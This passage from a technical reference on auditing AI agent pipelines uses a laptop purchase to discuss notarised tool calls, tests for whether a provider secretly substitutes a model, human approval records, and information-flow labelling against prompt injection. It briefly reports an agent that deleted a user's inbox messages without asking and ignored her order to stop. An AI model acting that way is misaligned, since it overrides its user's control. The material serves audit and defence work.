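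Figuera acknowledges that a service might collude with the operator, and that a call the agent never makes produces no receipt. Services also have little reason to issue receipts at present. A payment gateway keeps records anyway because it handles money, but the price tool's operator would be doing extra work for somebody else's auditor. Receipts are therefore most likely to be missing for the price tool, where they are most needed to check the purchase.

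Numbering the entries can help an auditor notice that one is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) places independent witnesses at five points, including model calls, tool calls and writes to an agent's memory, and each witness numbers its entries in sequence. An auditor who receives entries 41, 42 and 44 knows that entry 43 is missing. The witness has to assign the numbers, because a harness that omits a call can number the remaining entries 41, 42 and 43. Each witness covers only the traffic that passes through it.

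For the laptop purchase, the possible second records look like this:

| Step | Who could keep a second record | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier list | The team that runs the database | A list the agent took from somewhere else |
| 2. Prices | The tool's operator, or a recorder on the company's network | Requests to other price services, or by another connection |
| 3. Comparison | The model's provider | Calls to a different provider |
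| 4. Employee's edit | The system that stores the document | Changes to a copy outside that system |
| 5. Order | The payment gateway | Purchases paid for in another way |

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of action with serious consequences, and comparing the two records routinely instead of waiting for a dispute. The audit trail should also state which kinds of action have no second writer. For the price requests, the company could record that the harness logged one request and that nobody else kept count. It could also mark the completeness of that part of the log as unknown, as CycloneDX allows for a list of components.

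## Checking hosted models and outside tools that do not attest themselves

A second record could show how many times the agent asked for prices, but the auditor also needs to know what the price tool returned and which model wrote the comparison. The company can gather some of this evidence itself, but the rest depends on how much the tool's operator and the model's provider are willing to do.

### Signed replies

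The simplest evidence for the price tool would be its operator's signature on every reply. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026, proposes a format for models that would suit tools with small changes. The server signs hashes of its output and the request, along with the time, a sequence number and a nonce (a value it uses only once). The recipient fetches the server's public key from a fixed web address, rebuilds the signed data and checks the signature. It also checks that the reply is recent, with a suggested limit of five minutes, and that the nonce is new.

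The hash of the request prevents the harness from passing off a genuine reply about one laptop as a reply about another. Signing both hashes prevents the operator from denying a price it quoted, and prevents the company from claiming a price the operator never quoted.

An auditor checking a month later can't apply the five-minute limit and may not find the signing key. The draft recommends changing signing keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list after another 30 days. The company should therefore save the provider's statement naming the key, because the provider signs that statement with a longer-lived key.

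For a hosted model, the signed data also include the model's name and a hash of its weights. The provider fills in these fields, so it could run a cheap model and sign the hash of an expensive one. The draft has a field for hardware evidence that would connect the signing key to the weights. Without that evidence, the customer has only the provider's signed claim, which the provider can't later deny making. According to Sharif, no production system yet signs outputs in a way that binds them to a model version and its training data.

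### Notarised web sessions

If the operator won't sign anything, the company can have a witness confirm what the server sent. A saved copy of an ordinary session doesn't prove this, because TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, gives the client and the server the same secret keys, so the client could have written the reply itself. A modified version of TLS could make servers sign what they send, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that every website would have to upgrade.

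Notarisation leaves the server alone and changes the client. The harness shares the client's half of the connection with a notary, using two-party computation, a technique by which two parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. TLSNotary, from the Ethereum Foundation, is a working implementation. For the price request it would go as follows:

1. The harness and the notary jointly set up the connection to the price tool. Neither has the whole key, and to the tool it looks like any other connection.
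2. The harness sends its request and receives the reply, which the notary cannot read.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The company later shows the auditor the laptop model and the price, and keeps its password for the service hidden.
5. The auditor checks the disclosed parts against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

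In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured how much the notary slows calls to five hosted models. The first call took roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds (16 to 77 percent) longer than a direct one, after about 1.5 seconds of setup. By the 32nd message of a conversation, calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time and the notary has to process all of it. A price request is short and has no history, so the delay should be close to that of a first call.

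The auditor has to trust the notary, because if the notary and the harness work together, they have the whole key and can forge any reply. A notary run by the company therefore gives an outsider little assurance. The public notary in the experiments was independent but allowed only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several parties or running the notary in trusted hardware. The trusted hardware added about 12 percent to the total time.

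Even with an honest notary, the company can choose among genuine replies. The company could request prices ten times and present the session it likes best, or reuse an old one, since the design doesn't guarantee that a proof is fresh. The notary also can't supply the missing count of price requests, because it doesn't learn which server the harness contacted.

A proxy in trusted hardware can forward the request and sign the exchange. This is faster, and slowed calls by at most 20 percent, but the proxy handles the unencrypted text. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that gets public market prices through such a proxy but notarises its calls to the model, because those prompts are confidential. Neither method is ideal if a routing service assembles the agent's requests. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), ordinary notarisation would then either expose the plain text to the service,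 fail to support complex requests, or require computationally heavy proofs about the whole exchange.

A notarised reply proves that a server sent certain data, but not that the data are true. *Trusted Compute Units* (2025) points out that such methods don't verify the computation that generated the data. If the price tool's list is a week out of date, the company gets a notarised copy of last week's price. The harness could also change the price after receiving it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a single proof that covers both the session and the program that processes the reply. This approach might work for a short program that picks the lowest price.

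### Asking a second source

Someone has to consult another source to check whether $1,100 is the right price. The harness could send the same query to another price service, or read the supplier's own website, and record both answers. The first tool's operator doesn't have to agree to this or even know about it. In a sample agent description by Grigor and colleagues, a committee of seven members verifies the price feed.

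Agreement between two sources is evidence that the price is correct, which neither a signature nor a notary can provide. The evidence is weak if both services copy their prices from the same feed, just as two rebuilders with the same software can share a flaw. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because prices can change between queries and a supplier may quote different customers different amounts. The company can accept differences of up to, say, 5 percent, but then a dishonest tool can add 4 percent to every price unnoticed. If only the harness observes the two replies, it can invent both, so an outsider would want at least one of them notarised.

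The company has to do this at the time of purchase. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a protocol for re-running the stages of an AI pipeline that reuses the recorded value of anything live, such as a price. This makes the later steps repeatable, but it can't show that the tool ever returned that value.

### Testing which model answers

The provider in step 3 advertises "M-2" and could save money by answering with something cheaper. The substitute might be a smaller model or a *quantised* copy of the right one, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the checks open to a customer who sees only text, and most of them failed:

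- **Asking the model its name.** Most models give their family and developer but can't reliably report their size or quantisation, and a hidden instruction can usually make them give a false name.
- **Training a classifier on the model's style.** Such classifiers distinguish unrelated models well, but on original and quantised versions they scored about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss.
- **Comparing exam scores.** On one widely used test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantised copy 77.8.
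- **Comparing large samples of text statistically.** When the provider used the quantised model for only a fifth of its answers, the test performed no better than chance.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Token probabilities, which some providers return with the text, are much better evidence, but a provider can stop returning them.

Newer tests do better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each word) and often add instructions that customers don't see. Such choices shift all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts and runs a private copy of the claimed model to score every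 answer:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

The sums run over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. *s* is how surprising a token is under the model, and *H* and *σ*² are the expected value and variance of *s* at that point. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift that all the answers share. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and accuses the provider if there are more than honest configurations normally produce.

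The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent for the 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The test almost always failed in one setting, where the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. There it detected the switch at most 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. It also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

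This test requires the model's weights, and the laptop company doesn't have M-2's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares the suspect service with a trusted one that offers the same model, so it can work for closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes a similar approach with 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT. These tests help a customer who buys through a reseller and can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own, but a company that buys directly from the developer has nothing to compare its service with.

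A provider can also cheat by serving the right model but letting it reason less than the customer paid for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves this case out, on the grounds that a reseller who bills by the token gains nothing from it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit for it.

All these tests describe a service over a series of calls. A test the auditor runs in July gives only indirect evidence about the model that wrote a comparison in June. The company would have to test the provider regularly and keep the results.

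### Re-running a call

Re-running can check the exact call that produced the comparison, but the same prompt doesn't always give the same text. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

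The method requires the provider to draw its random numbers from an agreed seed. The verifier, who has the same weights, runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. Over 98 percent of tokens match. For the others, the verifier measures how much higher its own choice scored than the provider's. Rounding produces small gaps and a different model produces larger ones, so the verifier averages the gaps and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs.

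With three open models, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than a short comparison of laptops contains. For one model on mixed hardware, the average gap didn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, but another way of combining the gaps did. The provider does no extra computing. The verifier has to process every answer it checks, which is faster than generating the answer. Customers can already spot-check providers of open models by turning off random sampling, which removes the need for a seed.

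The earlier TOPLOC method has the provider save a fingerprint of the 128 largest internal values in the model's final layer. Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint that takes 25 to 75 percent less data and detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. But either fingerprint shows only that the text went through the model. A provider could write a comparison that favours a supplier it has a deal with, run it through the real M-2, and hand over valid fingerprints. Checking the tokens against the seed would expose this, because M-2 would not have generated those words.

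The tolerance may be unnecessary, because Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit on ordinary software, except with certain quantised models whose code adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The provider has to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together at each step. All but the last rarely change. If an auditor doesn't have the same chips and repeats the computation on an ordinary processor, even a correct result may not match, as *Hawkeye* (2026) describes. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding, and for one part of a small model it matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly.

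Providers could also make their systems deterministic from the start. *Vosti* (2026) presents a system that gives identical results however the server groups its requests, at a speed comparable to production systems when most of the work is generating output. The verifier would still need the same software as the provider, because two deterministic systems can give different results for the same request (*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, 2026).

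Without the weights, the laptop company can only send M-2 the same prompt again and compare the answers' meanings. Alimoğlu tested this with a model answering factual questions. The protocol re-runs the question several times and accepts the recorded answer if its median distance in meaning from the new ones is below a threshold. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers to unrelated questions. But when the recorded answer was a confident falsehood about the right question, the protocol accepted it in 27 of 29 trials, and more re-runs didn't help. One such answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles and scored 0.115, far below the threshold of 0.608. A comparison that swapped two suppliers' prices would probably pass too.

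A threshold set for each question from the spread of the new answers caught 19 of the 29 falsehoods and missed 10. With five re-runs it rejected no honest answers, but with three it rejected 3 of 15. These results come from small samples in one artificial pipeline.

Asking the same provider again has a more basic flaw, because a substitute model's second answer would agree with its first. The second answer tests the harness's record more than the provider's honesty. A notarised session tests that record better because it shows that the provider's server sent this exact comparison. The provider's own stored copy of the call would also show this.

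### Hardware and proofs for secret weights

A provider that won't release its weights can run the model in attested hardware, where the evidence includes hashes of the software and the weights. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100. Output fell by 15 percent with a single request and by 3 percent with 64 at once, and the first token took 9 to 16 percent longer to arrive. These slowdowns are small, but the experiment didn't measure the effect on large models that run on many chips.

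The evidence must also be tied to the customer's own connection, or the provider could show evidence from a trustworthy machine and answer from another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to do this without changing the service's software, so the price tool's operator could use it too. With new evidence for every connection, the test server handled about 271 requests a second. Batching raised this to 2,894, or 94 percent of the speed of ordinary TLS, but it delays the customer's confirmation.

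The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Grigor and colleagues note that attackers have extracted keys from such hardware. A hash of secret weights shows only that the provider ran the same weights in June as in May, so someone who has tested those weights has to confirm that they are M-2. The evidence should also cover any instructions the provider adds.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves that those weights produced this output from this input, without revealing anything else about them. Generating the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues quote about 2,646 seconds per token for a 2025 system with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 700-token comparison would take three weeks to prove. Newer systems may be faster, but leading models are also much larger. For now, these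 proofs suit small programs, such as one that adds up an order.

### Evidence for the price and the comparison

Applied to the laptop purchase, the methods answer the five questions about a step as follows:

| Step and method | Who did it | Record unchanged | What software ran | Who authorised it | Result correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Signed reply | The operator's key | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
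| 2. Notarised session | The tool's server, if the notary is honest | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| 2. Second source | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| 3. Notarised session | The provider's server, if the notary is honest | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| 3. Substitution test | Open | Open | Likely model, over many calls | Open | Open |
| 3. Re-run with weights and seed | Open | Large changes would show | The model, within a tolerance | Open | Open |
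| 3. Attested hardware | A machine with the provider's key | Yes, if it signs the reply | Yes | Open | Open |
| 3. Zero-knowledge proof | Open | Yes, for the proven input and output | The model's calculation | Open | Open |

None of the methods proves who authorised the step. A notarised request can show that the harness used the company's password for the price tool, but not that the agent had permission to use it.

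The company can have an independent notary notarise both calls, and can query a second price service, without either provider's help. These steps don't verify M-2's identity, so the gap entry for step 3 still has to list the missing attestation of the weights. The auditor can check part of the comparison, whichever model wrote it, by checking every price in the text against the notarised reply from step 2.

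## Human edits and approvals as steps in the chain

The agent ordered from text that an employee had changed in step 4, so the auditor can't verify what it relied on just by confirming every price in the hosted model's comparison. A log might record her part only as "approved by purchasing, 10:20", which doesn't show whether she rewrote the text, read it, or agreed to spend the money.

### Editing, reviewing and authorising

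Editing, checking and approving are separate acts, even when one person does all three within a minute. An employee can fix a typo without checking any prices, and a manager can authorise an order without reading the comparison.

| Act | What a system can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the content | Account, time, and hashes of the text before and after | Her grounds for the change |
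| Reviewing the content | Account, time, a hash of the version she saw, her verdict and comments | Whether she read it closely or understood it |
| Authorising an action | Account, time, and the exact action, such as the supplier, quantity and price | Whether she understood the consequences |

The account is also only a stand-in for the person, since a colleague may use a computer she left unlocked.

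There is some indirect evidence of whether a reviewer paid attention. If she approved a twenty-page comparison two seconds after opening it, she almost certainly didn't read it. Leaving it open for twenty minutes doesn't show that she did, since she may have been away from her desk. She can also sign a written statement of her reasons, which proves that she gave those reasons but not that they were the real ones.

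### Edit histories in content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a detailed format for edit histories that comes from photography and video. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators use it to attach signed records, called "content credentials", to files. The standard also covers PDFs and office documents, so the laptop company could use it for the comparison.

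Each record, called a manifest, lists actions such as "opened" or "cropped", identifies the files that went into the result (its "ingredients"), and contains a hash of the content. In an example from C2PA, a newspaper's editor opens a photo from a journalist's camera, crops it and darkens its edges. The new manifest identifies the original photo as the parent and lists both edits.

Suppose someone then changes the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard. If the program keeps the old manifest, the hash no longer matches and validation fails. A reader learns that the file changed after signing, but not how, when or by whom. If the program strips the manifest, the file looks like one that never had credentials.

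The next supporting program to open the stripped file can list it as an ingredient. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), a validator that finds an ingredient without a manifest reports "unknown provenance". This notice is informational, so the finished file can still pass validation. It resembles a gap entry without a reason. However, validators don't report it for ingredients that were inputs to a computation, such as a prompt or an image given to an AI model. If the price list in the laptop purchase had no credentials, a manifest for the model's comparison could list it as an input without triggering the notice.

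If an ingredient has a manifest, the program checks the manifest when it adds the ingredient and stores the result. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide *Writing ingredients*, a file's credentials can be valid while an ingredient's are invalid, and the reverse. Someone who sees only that the final file passed may therefore miss a failed check on an ingredient.

A reader can sometimes recover a stripped manifest if the creator stored a copy in a repository, by searching for it with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes to the image. The recovered manifest shows the earlier history, but not who made the edit in the program that doesn't support manifests.

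Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* also has a true-or-false field that the signing software sets to true to declare that it has listed every action performed on the file. If the field is false or absent, readers may assume that there were other actions. Google's *actions assertion.proto*, code written for version 2.4, treats the field as required. Readers still have to trust the software that made the declaration.

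These manifests contain little about the person who made the edit. The time given for each action is not a trusted timestamp. The standard reason codes cover only the removal of information, such as personal data or trade secrets, so the laptop company would have to define its own code for "supplier delivers late". In version 2.0, C2PA dropped the field for the people involved, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* attributes edits to whoever signs the manifest. To name the employee, the company would need an extension such as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, which lets a person prove control of a digital identity and tie it to the file.

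### Records of code review

Version 1.2 of SLSA added the Source Track, which grades how a software project manages, records and reviews changes to its source code. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a permanent history, with evidence of who changed what, recorded when the change was made. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the project's own rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to every change in a protected branch, a line of development that outsiders cannot alter directly.

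SLSA's *Source* sets conditions for Level 4 that would suit other kinds of review. The approval must cover the final version, so any change made during review needs review too. Approval in one context, such as a particular branch, doesn't carry over to another. The system must also show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. Under these rules, the employee's approval of the comparison would lapse if the agent rewrote a paragraph afterwards.

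The resulting evidence shows whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities were involved, but not how well anyone reviewed the code. SLSA mentions a "code review" attestation as an example but leaves its format to each platform, so two platforms may describe the same review differently. SLSA requires review at Level 4, but its list of values for summary attestations stops at Level 3, probably by oversight.

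SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, such as a bot that moves code between repositories or updates dependencies. It defines a trusted robot as one whose identity and code no single party can influence. An agent that reads messages from strangers fits that definition poorly. If a company exempted one anyway, a reader who knew only the SLSA level might assume that two people had agreed to the agent's changes.

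OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, makes human approval an explicit step in producing code with AI. The TODO Group, a network for companies' open-source offices, describes how it works. OpenFab turns a user's request in ordinary language into a specification with automated tests. It then writes or changes the code, runs the tests, and signs a provenance attestation if they pass. An approval gate requires a set number of people from a defined group to agree, such as two out of five, and nobody can merge their own change. The attestations travel with the code, so an auditor can check them without the original hosting platform.

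The number of approvals is easy to verify, but two reviewers who each assume the other has read the code provide less protection than one who reads it carefully. The TODO Group says existing provenance formats may not fully capture the level of human review.

An auditor may also want to know which parts of a text or program a person wrote. Invariant Systems' *AIIR* creates receipts for commits (saved sets of changes) whose authors declare that they used AI. Each receipt covers a whole commit, so it doesn't separate a person's ten lines from a model's thousand, and AIIR cannot detect undeclared use. The C2PA format is more precise for images and video, because an action can specify the region it changed and carry the label "human edits". Both approaches depend on an honest declaration. An editing program can record that a person typed a sentence, but the person may have copied it from a chatbot.

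### An approval the agent cannot write

An agent told to ask for approval may not do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to.

A confirmation in the agent's log may not be evidence of authorisation. In Zhao's email case, the message to the press address (tx-23) was confirmed in the agent's chat window, but it broke the firm's policy because the authorisation server had no permission, or "grant", for it. A valid grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person has to approve it before the agent sends the email. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count.

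The record shows only that the agent's interface logged a click on "confirm" under the user's account. It does not establish that the user made that click or wanted the email to go out, though both may well be true. The IETF's AIMS draft likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Zhao's proof about unlogged actions extends to approvals. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect. If only the agent's side records the approval, an auditor can never properly classify a claim of compliance as supported. The same applies if an independent writer records the approval but omits a required detail. For example, if the payment gateway logged only that the employee approved "an order for laptops", the record would be the same whether she agreed to $1,100 or $1,500 each.

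A writer other than the agent therefore has to tie the approval to the action's details. Sometimes the visible details are not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine and the command is exact, but its effect depends on the script's contents. An approval of that command would have to include the script's hash, as Zhao's policy includes the attachment's.

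### How carefully people review requests

Yan tested how well 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For another, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

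The standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approval of each action did (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. Yan's figures imply that the group with standing rules stopped about 40 percent of the overreach and the group that judged every action about 60 percent. Even with approval of each action, the most protective design, people therefore explicitly approved roughly four in ten of the overreaching actions.

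The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 had a person's approval, so an auditor reading the logs would find human approval for most of the actions that nobody had originally requested.

Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and some may have approved an extra action because they thought it was useful. The result is stronger evidence that what people approve often differs from what they first requested, and weaker evidence that they would be this permissive at work.

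*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found problems with user review in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because the study started from reports of trouble, it can't show how often review prevents problems.

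Professional developers describe similar pressures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely participants examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and the time available. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't assume that every approval in a log was a considered decision.

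People may also review differently from how they say they do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that projects merged changes co-written with AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The records contain less evidence of scrutiny for the AI co-written changes, though those changes may have been simpler.

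Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that they understood the limits or were aware of the bias.

### Approving a defined batch

Zhao recommends that people approve a defined batch of actions once, because asking them to approve each action separately may encourage automation bias. In the email case, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against that list.

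A batch differs from the standing rules in Yan's experiment because someone who approves five named files for one lawyer knows what will go out. Someone who allows an agent to "send information" is accepting messages that nobody has written yet, so Yan's results don't count directly against batches. But Zhao hasn't tested whether people read a batch more carefully than a single request, so the case for batches is stronger on checkability than on attention. A careless approval now affects everything on the list, though a company can limit the damage by setting a maximum total and an early expiry date.

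The timing of the request may matter too. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. This preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, but an early checkpoint lets someone reject a supplier before the agent prepares an order with it.

### The employee's edit in the laptop purchase

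Suppose the hosted model's draft compared three approved suppliers and recommended Birch at $1,040 per laptop. The employee deleted Birch, and the agent ordered forty laptops from Alder at $1,100. The system that stores the document could sign a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account and time | The employee's account, Tuesday, 10:20 |
| Text before | Hash matches the reply the harness received from the hosted model |
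| Text after | Hash matches the file the agent used for the order |
| Change | Birch removed; recommendation changed to Alder |
| Review of the remaining text | No record |
| Grounds for the change | Not recorded; the system doesn't ask for them |
| Authorisation of the order | No approval that names the supplier, quantity and price |

The two hashes connect her edit to the steps before and after it. If she had edited a copy outside the system and pasted it back, the final text would still match, but the record would show only one large change, not the edits that led to it.

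The auditor can calculate from the signed difference that removing Birch cost the company $2,400, but can't tell whether this was a mistake, a favour to Alder or good judgement. If the employee explains a month later that Birch delivered late last year, delivery records can confirm the delays, which makes her explanation plausible but doesn't prove it was her reason on Tuesday. A reason written at the time would be more convincing because nobody had complained yet. However, people who must give a reason for every edit will soon type "other".

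The missing authorisation is easier to fix. Before the agent orders, the gateway could ask her to approve forty laptops of a named model from Alder, at no more than $1,100 each, by Friday. It would record her answer itself and refuse any order outside those terms. If Alder could only ship in two deliveries, the same approval could cover both orders. The auditor would have independent evidence of what her account agreed to buy, but the gap entry for step 4 would still list her reasons for removing Birch as unknown.

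## Rating the output by its weakest step

The auditor now has some evidence for most steps of the laptop purchase but still has to decide how much to trust the whole order. The most cautious way to combine the evidence is the weakest-link rule, which rates an output no higher than the lowest-rated step that influenced it.

Suppose each step *s* has a grade *e*(*s*) for the evidence behind it, and *A* is the set of steps that influenced the output, either directly or through other steps. The output's grade is

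*g* = min { *e*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *A* }

The auditor can also work through the pipeline in order, giving each result the lowest grade among the step that produced it and that step's inputs. Both methods give the same answer, so a company can calculate grades while the agent is still running.

### Grading the laptop purchase

The following scale is a simplification for this reference and not an industry standard.

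| Grade | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|
| 0 | No record from the party that carried out the step |
| 1 | A record by that party itself |
| 2 | Confirmation by a second writer |
| 3 | Confirmation by a second writer, and an attested environment |

Suppose the supplier database and the payment gateway run on attested hardware, and an outside party keeps matching records of what they send and receive. Steps 1 and 5 then get a 3. The price tool's operator supplies no record of step 2, and the harness's note of the reply is only a customer's account of someone else's work, so step 2 gets a 0. The hosted model's provider names the model it says it ran, so step 3 gets a 1. Step 4 also gets a 1, because the company's own document system recorded the employee's edit.

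The grades are 3, 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the order gets a 0. This means the auditor has no evidence from the tool that the price was right, though it may have been.

If the company confirms the prices with a second source, and an independent notary vouches for that source's reply, step 2's rating rises to 2. The order's rating rises only to 1, because the comparison and the edit are still rated 1. The company would have to improve both to raise the order's rating further. Even then, the order couldn't be rated above 2, because no hardware can attest to the employee's edit.

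Some kinds of evidence have no natural ranking. One step may have a second writer but run on an ordinary server, while another runs on attested hardware but only its operator keeps a record. The auditor can then list the kinds of evidence behind each step and keep only those that all the steps share. These two steps share only an operator's record, so the output rates lower than either of them. Mathematicians call this shared rating the *meet*, or greatest lower bound, of the steps' ratings. An ordering in which any two ratings have both a meet and a least upper bound is a *lattice*.

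The four-point scale hides this problem because none of its ratings fits a step with attested hardware but no second writer. It also rates a second record of the tool's reply and a second opinion on the price the same, although only the second opinion can reveal a wrong price.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba set out the rule in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier work on military computers had concentrated on preventing leaks, but Biba was concerned with sabotage. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs may read it, but logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it.

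Biba gave every program and file an integrity level. Under his "low-water-mark" policy, a program that reads a lower-level file drops to that file's level:

new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

The program may then change only files at or below its new level. If information passes from one file through a program into a second file, the second file can't outrank the first, because the program ranks no higher than the file it read and the second file ranks no higher than the program. Biba proved that this holds for a path of any length.

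Biba also wrote that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior." A program that reads one low-level file can lose the ability to change files it needs, and it can recover only by starting again. In a variant, a program may write to any file, but the file then drops to the program's level. Careless programs can eventually reduce every file to the lowest level. Biba thought this variant poorly suited to a computer system because it reveals improper changes without preventing them.

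That drawback matters less to an auditor who arrives after the company has paid. Biba also described an audit version that blocks nothing and only calculates a "current corruption level" for each program and file, using the same minimum. A file's level is the lowest level of information that *could* have gone into it. He noted that tracing the data a program actually used could refine this result.

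His levels originally expressed how much damage sabotage could cause. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, once writing to a file can lower its level, the level represents quality rather than importance. Evidence grades are closer to a measure of quality.

### How FIDES labels an agent's data

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft present FIDES, a system that applies the rule to agents. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and hopes that an agent will follow them. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and separately records who may read it. The basic mechanism has four steps:

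1. Each tool result arrives with a label.
2. The system gives the whole conversation the worst label of anything in it, because it can't tell which parts the model used.
3. Whatever the model writes next, including a request to use a tool, gets the conversation's label.
4. Before an action with serious consequences, a policy engine checks the labels and blocks the action if the request or its arguments are untrusted.

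Costa and colleagues place "untrusted" at the top of their ordering, so they take a least upper bound where Biba takes a minimum, with the same effect. Labels that list who may read the data work like evidence without a ranking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent writes a reply after reading one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may read the reply, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

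With these four steps alone, a single untrusted email would bar the agent from consequential actions for the rest of the run. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The main model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the text needs summarising, a separate model with no tools reads it and puts the summary in another variable. The agent can then send a colleague a summary of three emails, and nothing in the emails can change who receives it, though an attacker may still corrupt the summary. The main model can also open a variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. CaMeL, a stricter design, doesn't allow the main model to open variables when planning.

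Some plans depend on the content of the untrusted text. For example, the main model can get a yes-or-no answer from the separate model on whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions.

In the laptop purchase, the agent could similarly ask for only the name of one approved supplier. But the choice between Birch and Alder is also a single bit, and it made a difference of $2,400. Restricting the form of an answer protects well against hidden instructions, but it does little to stop a false price from changing which supplier is named.

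### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

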